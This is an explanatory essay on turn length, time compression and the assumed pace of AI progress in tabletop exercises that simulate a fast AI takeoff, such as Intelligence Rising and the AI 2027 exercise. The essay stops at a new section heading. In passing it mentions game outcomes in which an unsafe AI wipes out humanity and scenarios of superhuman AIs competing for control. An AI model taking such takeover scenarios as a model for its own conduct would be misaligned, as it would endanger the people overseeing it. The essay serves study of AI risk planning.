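# Time compression and turn length in exercises that simulate a fast AI takeoff

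## How an exercise fits months of AI progress into an afternoon

A tabletop exercise is a serious role-playing game in which a dozen or so people play through an imagined stretch of the future. Each takes the part of someone with power over events, such as a president, a chief executive or a defence minister. A facilitator runs the exercise and tells them what their decisions lead to. The method comes from military wargames, which go back to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, and has since spread to business, medicine and politics. Its use for artificial intelligence is recent. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out a role-play on AI strategy in July 2017, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). That role-play grew into Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams playing governments and technology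 companies race to build advanced AI.

Some of these exercises deal with an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff counts as fast if it takes months or a few years. The usual reason for expecting a fast one is a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research help build better ones, which then do the research even faster.

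Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argue in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* for playing a scenario out rather than asking an expert to write it. The outcome depends on how several actors' choices interact, they argue, and one person thinking alone follows such interactions badly. They cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took on the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Those were ordinary human conflicts, so the result may not carry over to a technology that nobody has yet lived with. But it suggests that the useful part of an exercise is the interaction between players, which also takes the most time.

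Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe full-scale wargames that run for days, sometimes more than a week, and take months or even a year or more to plan. Decision games are shorter, taking an hour or two. Players answer questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't change the story. A tabletop exercise falls between the two. The players' decisions have consequences, but one facilitator can often run it in an afternoon.

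### What happens in one turn

Play proceeds in turns, which some designers call rounds or moves. In each turn, players decide what to do, the facilitator resolves their actions, and the scenario date moves forward. The details vary, but a game written for a retreat of Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, follows a typical order with unusually exact timings.

In this game, each turn opens with a 30-second briefing on the state of the world. The teams negotiate openly for two minutes, making proposals and challenging each other, then spend another two minutes striking private deals, which may contradict what they have just said in public. Each team then has two minutes to submit one to three actions in secret, and nobody learns what the others chose until the results are out. To resolve the turn, a language model acting as game master takes all five teams' actions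 together, works out what they produce and narrates the outcome. The date moves forward, and a new briefing begins.

In most other exercises, a person resolves the players' actions, often with dice. Avin and colleagues separate private actions from public ones and put the results into a "world update" at the start of the next turn. After the last turn, they hold a debrief where the facilitator reveals what the players could not see, and the players say which developments surprised them or seemed wrong.

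In an invented example, the briefing is dated July 2027 and reports that an American company's newest model now does most of the company's research. The US president demands inspectors on site. The chief executive agrees in the open session, then secretly orders the research to continue at full speed, while China orders a cyberattack on the company. The facilitator rolls dice for the attack, rules that the inspectors got in, and announces that it is now October. Unless the facilitator makes up a date, the players can't tell whether the inspectors arrived in the first week of July or the last week of September. The date matters because a model that improves every few weeks might be a different system by late September.

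### The AI 2027 exercise

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI research speeds itself up until superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that made it, also turned it into an exercise, which its *About Us* page says takes 4 hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Play starts at April 2027 in the scenario. A US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and research is accelerating on both sides.

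The makers start there because it is the last moment in their scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, but that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. Starting late also means players spend no time at the table on the earlier years of slower progress, an advantage the makers do not mention.

The makers had run the exercise more than 30 times when they wrote the page. Players included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China​​​​‌ invades Taiwan in some, and a world war breaks out in a few. The makers give no counts, only words like "most" and "sometimes", so these frequencies are their general impression.

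Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has described a dozen-person session he played in. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered "a few months", and the AI grew more capable each round at the pace of the forecast. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll decided its values. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one represented the entire AI safety community.

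A later version of the exercise keeps this pace but starts in January 2028, according to the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, which announced a session titled *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. In the scenario, a leading US company by then has an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding and human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The roles are the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and the session lasts three to four hours.

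A four-hour exercise has room for at most eight 30-minute turns, or six if the introduction, a break and the debrief take an hour in total. Six turns cover six months if each represents one month, or 18 months if each represents three.

### Scenario time, table time and the compression ratio

In these exercises, scenario time is the time that passes in the simulated world, and table time is the time that passes for the players. The compression ratio is scenario time divided by the table time spent on it. The ratios below are calculations from the turn lengths that designers and players give, not figures published by the designers.

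If "a few months" means three, or 90 days, Adler's 30-minute round compresses time by about 4,300 to 1 (90 days × 48 half-hours per day = 4,320). If the round covered one month instead, the shortest turn in the Montréal version, the ratio would fall to 1,440 to 1.

Intelligence Rising simulates a much longer period. Avin and colleagues report games of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. They do not say how long a turn takes to play, but if a two-year turn took an hour, the ratio of simulated time to playing time would be about 17,500 to 1 (2 × 365 × 24 = 17,520).

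The one-hour turn is an assumption, but a rough check puts it in the right range. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count almost 200 hours of play over 43 games, or about 4.6 hours per game. With four to eight turns per game, each turn would last about 35 to 70 minutes, and a turn covering two years would compress time by a factor of about 15,000 to 30,000. The check is only rough because the number of turns comes from an early version of the game and the hours come from later ones.

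The Contrary Research game compresses time even more. The briefing, talks and orders in each round take six and a half minutes in total. The rules describe six rounds of about six months each, or three years, but they also set the game between mid-2026 and mid-2028, which allows only four months per round. The ratio of simulated to real time is about 40,000 to 1 with six-month rounds and 27,000 to 1 with four-month rounds, not counting the time it takes to resolve the orders.

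At the other extreme, a designer can simulate a single meeting instead of covering months. In the "Day After AGI" exercises of RAND (2025), an American policy research organisation, players act as a committee of the US National Security Council facing a crisis after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The simulated meeting can last about as long as a real one, so the ratio of simulated to real time can be close to 1 to 1 while the players talk. The format is popular. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The drawback is that a single meeting leaves out most of what its decisions would lead to over the following months.

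Exercises can have the same compression ratio but different turn lengths. A group that played ten-minute turns of one month each would compress time by 4,320 to 1, the same as a group with half-hour turns of three months. But its players would make decisions three times a quarter instead of once, and could respond in August to something that happened in July. They would have only ten minutes to discuss each decision instead of thirty.

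The ratio is also only an average over the turn. Players negotiate at ordinary human speed, and the scenario date doesn't change until the facilitator advances it. Ten minutes of negotiation can represent a ten-minute phone call or a month of diplomacy, and players at the same table may well interpret it differently.

### One clock for seconds, weeks and years

All this is harder in an exercise about a fast takeoff than in one about, say, a flood, because the processes that matter run at such different speeds. At 4,320 to 1, one minute of play stands for three days. The table below applies the two main ratios to a few processes that could matter in the same scenario, using round durations chosen for illustration.

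| Process in the scenario | Scenario time | Table time at 4,320 to 1 | Table time at 17,520 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system takes one step in a cyberattack | 1 second | 0.0002 seconds | 0.00006 seconds |
| Two leaders speak by phone | 1 hour | 0.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| A cabinet weighs a decision | 1 week | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| A legislature passes a law | 1 year | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
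| A company builds a chip factory | 3 years | 6 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The steps in the top row happen too fast to play one by one, so whoever plays the AI has to bundle millions of them into one order. The bottom row has the opposite problem in the AI 2027 exercise, which ends before a chip factory ordered in the first turn would open. Cabinet discussions are also hard to fit in, because a president and a handful of advisers can hardly state their positions in 2 minutes 20 seconds, let alone change each other's minds. If they take the full half-hour, one discussion uses up three months, in which a real cabinet could have met dozens of times.

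The obvious remedy is to have each turn cover less time, but the exercise then takes longer to play. There are nine months between April 2027 and the end of that year, when the forecast has superhuman AI arriving. At three months a turn, the players cover this period in three turns, or an hour and a half. At one month a turn, they need nine turns and four and a half hours, which is longer than the whole session. At one week a turn, they would need about 39 turns, or nearly 20 hours.

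Shortening the period each turn simulates helps only up to a point, because every turn has its own overhead. Whether a turn covers a week or a year, the facilitator has to brief the players, read their orders, settle conflicts between them and explain the results. If a half-hour turn is divided equally among 8 to 14 players, each gets two to four minutes of the table's attention, and that leaves no time for the facilitator to speak. Players can hold private talks at the same time, but a single facilitator mostly has to make rulings one after another.

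So the designer has to decide which processes the clock will suit and which it will distort, and this choice can affect the result. For example, the government in an exercise might react too late to stop a dangerous AI system. The technology may move too fast for a real government as well, or the player acting as president may have been late because the turns allowed only three decisions between April and the new year.

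## Choosing how fast AI advances in the scenario

Designers have to decide how fast the AI improves before they can decide how much time a turn should cover. They usually set this pace before the players arrive, which makes it an input to the exercise, so the exercise can't be evidence for it. If the script has superintelligence arriving in the fifth turn, for example, no one can learn from the exercise when to expect superintelligence. The players' reactions may still be informative, but only about a world where AI advances at that pace.

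Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games of Intelligence Rising, AI companies moved faster than governments could regulate them. But they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players could have acted early and mostly didn't, but how far governments fell behind also depended partly on the designers' settings.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and now sets the pace for new ones, so a session that turns out like the scenario is not independent support for it.

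### Forecast, facilitator or technology tree

In the AI 2027 exercise, the AI's abilities follow a published forecast, so anyone who doubts the pace can look up its source and dispute it. But the forecast can't account for what a particular group of players will do. If they bomb a data centre or agree to a pause, the facilitator has to work out a new schedule on the spot.

Some exercises let the facilitator set the pace. Intelligence Rising had no fixed structure until 2019, so whoever ran the game presumably decided how fast AI progressed. This approach is flexible, but the facilitator's choices are hard to check afterwards. A facilitator who is running late could bring superintelligence forward by a turn without the players knowing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed and ran the game, acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally.

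Intelligence Rising now uses a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries lead to which. Each turn, teams divide their research capacity among projects, and finishing one opens up the next. The online version has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in ever more complex environments. The fourth and highest level contains "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

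With a tree, players can change the pace. They can poach researchers from each other, and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan slows American companies by cutting off their chips. But the designers still decide how much research each level takes, and the facilitator decides how much capacity a blockade destroys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that such disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, which must be partly due to those decisions.

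### Why Intelligence Rising runs fast

In the first official version of the game, the designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. The faster pace was also practical, because if advanced AI arrives soon, the geopolitical situation stays fairly familiar and players don't have to imagine the governments of a distant decade.

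Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that, to their chagrin, the faster pace had proved more accurate. They give neither their original estimates nor a measure of accuracy, so it's unclear how far off they had been. They also couldn't check the top of the tree, since nobody had built radically transformative AI. Still, their experience suggests that a designer's median estimate isn't automatically the safe choice.

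Their first reason limits what the game can show. If players leave expecting faster progress, the game has had its intended effect, but they have no new evidence about how fast AI will really advance.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The pace in *AI 2027* comes from *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025). They assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimate how long it would take to reach three further milestones. For each milestone, they first estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI help or more computing power for training. They then shorten that time using the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

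| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Median time to next milestone, humans alone | Median time to next milestone, with AI | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years* | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's work, but faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
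| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – | December 2027 |

\* With a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, so that this step takes no time.

The second step requires 19 years of human research, which would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, and the forecasters' simulation gives a median duration of 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The last step compresses 95 years of human research into about two months. The scenario runs slightly ahead of the forecast, whose median date for superintelligence is April 2028.

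The multipliers are much less certain than the table suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland think superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They multiplied several guesses about how much the coders could reduce these bottlenecks, got 5.8 and settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They used 25 instead, because two survey-based estimates were 26 and 24.

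One of those surveys went to friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and eight replied. The jump from 25 to 250 is also based on their answers, and the figure of 2,000 is a rough extrapolation from there. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that their work relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

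In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything during 2027. *AI 2027* estimates that this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. With three-month turns, the fastest case would fit within one turn and the slowest would take twenty.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

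### Revisions up to November 2026

The forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model, in large part because the forecasters now expected less of a speedup from AI before that point. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. If progress continued at that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

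By April, forecast timelines were getting shorter again. Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The big change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the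 acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening.

The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But their biggest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check it.

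These revisions mainly change when the takeoff begins, so an exercise that opens with a superhuman coder can adopt a new start date and leave nearly everything else alone. Updates on the speed of the takeoff have been more mixed. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to allow for the training needed before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. A designer who borrows the pace from a forecast should at least record which version it came from.

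### Using METR's time horizons

Designers who find all this too speculative could start from a measured trend. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the AI's success rate falls to 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the plot in November with much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

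If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in a three-month turn (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68) and eightfold in a year. An AI that started at 20 hours would reach about 95 hours in nine months, or nearly two and a half working weeks. In *AI 2027*, AI advances from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in the same length of time. These two paces are hard to compare because Lifland and colleagues consider it unclear what time horizon would correspond to even an automated coder.

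The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

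A more serious problem for predicting a takeoff is that AI does worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Deciding what research to do also takes judgment, and the takeoff forecast depends heavily on AI getting very good at it.

### The case for a slower takeoff

Many objections start from the fact that AI research needs experiments, which require computing power. A million extra researchers would still have to share the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they have already accounted for this, which is why a hundredfold speedup in coding becomes only a fivefold speedup in research.

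Others argue from Amdahl's law that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this argument leaves out the quality of the work. An AI that picked much better experiments would need fewer of them, even if each took as long as before.

The November evidence bears on the first of these objections. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that research at Anthropic sped up although the growth of computing power hadn't, which shouldn't have happened on the strictest view of the bottleneck. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will become a limit somewhat later, and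 thinks whether AI progress will keep accelerating could go either way. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about a number called r, which is how many times the value of AI's research work doubles each time total research effort doubles. Improvements come faster and faster if r is above 1, but the acceleration fades if r is below 1, because the problems then get harder more quickly than the AI gets better. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median works out to about 4. They report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 more recently, and that Erdil and Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch, think r is probably near or below 1.

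Researchers mostly estimate r from how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher figure by arguing that this method leaves out things the old algorithms couldn't have done with any amount of computing power. They may well be right, but these gains are hard to measure, and the speed of the takeoff still depends on a number that informed people put anywhere from below 1 to 4.

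The speed of physical production is less disputed. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because new chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity. Slow factories therefore don't stop the takeoff they describe, but they would delay many of its effects. An AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, but factories would still need time to build thousands of them. An exercise designer can account for this by giving factories and armies a slower schedule than research.

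Adoption may be slow as well. Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from its spread across the economy, and note that research and development generally accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from this spread, but think research could produce huge new capabilities first.

Even inside AI companies, there are signs of a gap between how AI performs on tests and in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

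### Running the same scenario at two paces

Because the pace of AI progress is so disputed, a designer would do better to run the same scenario at two or more speeds and report what changes. The fast version could follow *AI 2027*, with superintelligence arriving nine months after the superhuman coder. The slow version could follow Davidson's case without further acceleration, where research stays at three times human speed. The four years of human research needed to reach a superhuman AI researcher would then take 16 months, and the next 19 years' worth would take more than six years. These times are rough because Davidson's figure is for overall AI progress, while the human-only estimates are for software.

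In an exercise with six three-month turns, the fast group would have superintelligence by the end of the third turn, and the slow group would get a superhuman AI researcher in the sixth. Both groups should have the same roles, opening briefing and facilitator. If the US and China fail to reach an agreement in both groups, the speed of AI progress probably isn't the main obstacle. If they fail only in the fast group, any lesson about diplomacy holds only for a fast takeoff, and the designer should say so.

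Comparing paces would take more than one session at each, because groups and dice rolls vary. Intelligence Rising ran for 43 games, which would have been enough for a useful comparison, but its designers left the core rules largely unchanged throughout, so those games can't show what a slower pace would have done.

When one group plays a fast version of the scenario and another plays a slow one, turn length affects the comparison. If both groups play three-month turns, the slow group gets more decisions before each milestone, as real governments would if AI advanced more slowly. If the designer stretches the slow group's turns to a year to shorten the session, that group loses much of this advantage, and the two versions may produce similar results for that reason alone.

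## Fixed turn lengths

Once the designer has chosen a pace, the simplest approach is to make every turn cover the same amount of scenario time. If the first turn covers two years, so does the last, however fast AI is advancing by then.

Intelligence Rising uses turns of fixed length. In the game's early form, a turn covered one or two years. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre where the game originated, lists every turn as two years and describes exercises that often span ten to fourteen years, or five to seven turns. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, lists four to six turns of about 30 minutes each. A two-year turn played in 30 minutes compresses time by about 35,000 to 1.

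Long turns are hard to avoid in a game that covers a decade or more. With three-month turns of 30 minutes each, twelve years would take 24 hours to play, and the designers already have no playing time to spare. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game but "it just doesn't work".

One player of Intelligence Rising wrote up a simpler game with even longer turns, *AGI development role playing game*. It covers 15 years in about three hours, in five rounds of three years each. In each round, the groups have 20 minutes to make deals and choose one private action, then 10 minutes to present up to two public actions. The people running the game may take another 5 to 10 minutes to invent what happens next.

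### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The standard game has four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, and two technology companies, usually Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn starts with negotiation. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. These can be anything the players think of, such as a new law, a blockade or a recruitment drive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two creates an "attention economy", because a government that uses both actions on Taiwan has none left for regulating AI.

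Each team also has a stock of AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power, and must assign all of it to projects on the technology tree. No team sees the others' choices until everyone has committed. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, using dice and four scores that each team builds up during the game: soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.

In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts on a project. A 5 or 6 is a success, according to the players' slides. Assuming one success is enough to finish a project, a team that puts five units of talent on it has an 87% chance of finishing within the turn (1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87).

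The dice determine whether a project succeeds during the turn, but not when, so two events in the same turn could be almost two years apart.

### What stays comparable

Many of the rules are defined in turns. Talent produces a certain amount of research per turn. The US holds a presidential election every two turns, or four years, and the facilitator decides the result with a dice roll that accounts for things like unemployment and foreign interference. A team can win by leading every other team by three points in one of its four scores for a full turn.

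If the facilitator cut turns from two years to six months halfway through the game, research would go four times as fast, presidents would serve for one year instead of four, and a team could win by holding its lead for six months instead of two years. With fixed turns, the designer has to get these quantities right only once.

Fixed turns also let players plan ahead. A newly elected president knows they have two turns, and so four policy actions, before the next election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games had the best chance of ending well when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and then agreed on treaties with strict verification. With two-year turns, players can attempt all of this in an afternoon.

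Fixed turns also make runs easier to compare. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. That turn always covers the seventh and eighth years, so a designer can compare different groups' scores at that point without adjusting for time.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of how AI models judge the results of players' actions, makes a much stricter comparison. Its exercise has seven roles and six turns of one month each. The researchers used nine runs with 42 submissions each, or 378 in total. Different adjudicators ruled on the same submissions with the same dice rolls, so any difference in the rulings must come from the adjudicators. To make this possible, each role followed a script, which meant that no player could react to what had happened. Because the turn length never varied, the experiment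 doesn't show what a different length would have done.

The 43-game study of Intelligence Rising used much looser methods. Three facilitators ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. The team asked them to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17. For the study, each facilitator separately listed lessons and recurring events, and then they grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth author who had not run any of the games. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened "often", they are mostly relying on the memories of three people who had been discussing the games with each other for years. The study gives few exact counts, although the fixed turns would have made them possible.

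### How much AI changes within one turn

The main drawback of a long fixed turn is that a lot happens between decisions. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double almost seven times in a two-year turn (24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7), growing by a factor of about 100.

The table applies the same calculation to other turn lengths, starting from an AI with a time horizon of 20 hours. The one-year example is *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, in which language models play three turns per game. None of these exercises uses METR's trend in its rules, so the growth figures are only for comparison.

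| Turn length | Example | Doublings per turn | Growth per turn | A 20-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | *Thumb on the scale* | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 24 hours |
| 3 months | AI 2027 exercise, longest turns | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 36 hours |
| 1 year | *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* | 3.3 | 10 times | 200 hours |
| 2 years | Intelligence Rising | 6.7 | 100 times | 2,000 hours |
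| 3 years | *AGI development role playing game* | 10 | 1,000 times | 20,000 hours |

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months instead of 3.6, a two-year turn would contain six doublings and multiply the time horizon by 64 instead of 100. Either way, players with two-year turns write rules for an AI that can do half a week's work on its own, and by the time they can change those rules, it can do most of a year's work. This may be partly why government policy looked so slow in these games.

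The designers of Intelligence Rising created its technology tree in 2019 and 2020 with decades of progress in mind, so two-year turns may have seemed short. The game is also mostly about the years before a takeoff. It typically ended when a team developed radically transformative AI, and a dice roll then helped decide the outcome for humanity. The nine months that *AI 2027* allows between a superhuman coder and superintelligence would take up less than half of one turn.

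Long turns also exaggerate some distractions. Before presidential elections, the US team sometimes uses its actions solely to help the president or the president's party win. Each turn covers two years, so every second turn comes before an election, and a team that always did this would leave its AI policy unchanged for two years out of every four. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that political stability in the US could be critical to managing AI risk. That may well be true, but a real administration can campaign and regulate AI in the same week, while the US team has only two actions per turn.

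### Ties on the final turn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that more than one team often develops radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each of these teams then rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe, so the risk rises with the number of teams. If each system had a hypothetical 70% chance of being safe, the chance that every system was safe would be 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three.

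The two-year turn may have produced some of these ties. If one company finishes in January of the first year and another in September of the second, the game treats them as tied even though they finished 20 months apart. This is an inference from the length of the turns, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not raise it.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often a long turn would hide the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader is equally likely to finish at any point in a turn of T months, and the runner-up finishes g months later. Both finish in the same turn only if the leader finishes in the first T − g months, so the chance of a tie is (T − g)/T, or zero if the gap is at least as long as the turn.

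| Real gap between the two teams | Chance of a tie, 2-year turns | Chance of a tie, 1-year turns | Chance of a tie, 3-month turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 92% | 67% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 months | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the ties to the spread of breakthroughs. In their example, a team publishes a basic discovery, or the facilitator introduces one from outside, and several companies then put most of their research into the final system. Theft can also cause a tie, because both sides may end up rolling for safety if hackers steal the leader's research while the facilitator is resolving the final turn.

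This account is plausible, but turn length probably matters too. A team that makes a discovery has to wait until the next turn to assign talent to whatever it unlocks. If the discovery is public, rivals can start on the next step at the same time, so the discoverer gets no head start. The teams are then quite likely to finish together. If two teams each roll five dice for the final system, and one success is again enough, both finish in the same turn about 75% of the time. Shorter turns wouldn't stop discoveries from spreading, but a team that was a few months ahead could keep more of its lead. Turn length matters less for theft, because someone who copies a finished system is right behind its makers however long a turn lasts.

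Close finishes may also be realistic. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on *AI 2027*, two American companies begin 2027 one month behind the leader. A game with two-year turns would nearly always treat these three companies as tied. That seems reasonable for most purposes, though even one month can matter in a fast takeoff, since the last step to superintelligence in *AI 2027* takes only about two months. The leading Chinese company is more than six months behind, which the scenario calls "a lifetime in the AI world", yet the game would count a company six months behind as tied with the leader 75% of the time.

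More recent games of Intelligence Rising may have shorter turns. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a game in Paris that had reached 2026 after an hour and ended in 2027, so its turns were probably shorter than two years. Only one team deployed a dangerous system, which wiped out humanity, so no tie was involved. But one game is too few to show how common ties are, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many occurred in earlier games. Long turns probably caused some of those ties, but we can't tell how many.

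### Ordering events and splitting the last turn

Biologists have had a similar problem with cell models in which each gene or protein is either on or off and all of them update at once. *A Dynamic Analysis of IRS-PKR Signaling in Liver Cells* cites work by Klemm and colleagues, who found that many of the stable patterns in such models disappeared when the timing changed slightly. Those patterns may have come from the simultaneous updates rather than the biology. *Boolean model of growth signaling, cell cycle and apoptosis* describes one remedy, which is to update every element once per step, one at a time, in a new random order, so that each change can affect the next.

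A facilitator could do much the same by giving events a date within the turn. Each team that finishes the final system in a two-year turn could roll an eight-sided die for the quarter in which it finished. Two teams would then tie only one time in eight, and they would finish eight months apart on average. It would be fairer to favour teams that had invested more, for instance by moving a team's date one quarter earlier for each extra success it rolled.

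Recording the date when each team finishes makes little difference unless the other teams can act on it. The teams wrote their orders before anyone knew who would finish first, so the facilitator would need to stop after the first team finishes and let the others respond. They might offer a deal, although last-minute negotiations in these games usually fail, or they might attack. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Removing an accidental tie might therefore lead to a war, though the war would result from the players' own decisions.

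Splitting the last turn gives players more chances to make decisions. Four six-month parts of 15 minutes each would take an hour instead of half an hour. But the designer would have to adjust every rule measured in turns. A team with five dice has an 87% chance of finishing in two years, and if it rolled all five every six months, it would be almost certain to finish. To keep the overall chance at 87%, the chance in each six-month part has to be about 40% (1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87). The designer would also have to adjust the teams' budgets and policy actions, or governments would be able to do four times as much per year.

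The facilitator also needs a rule for when to split a turn. Splitting turns as soon as a team starts work on the final system would reveal secret research, because the other teams would notice the change. It would be safer to announce before the game that every turn from a certain date on will be shorter, but the designer would then have to guess when the takeoff will start.

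## Turn lengths that shrink as AI progress speeds up

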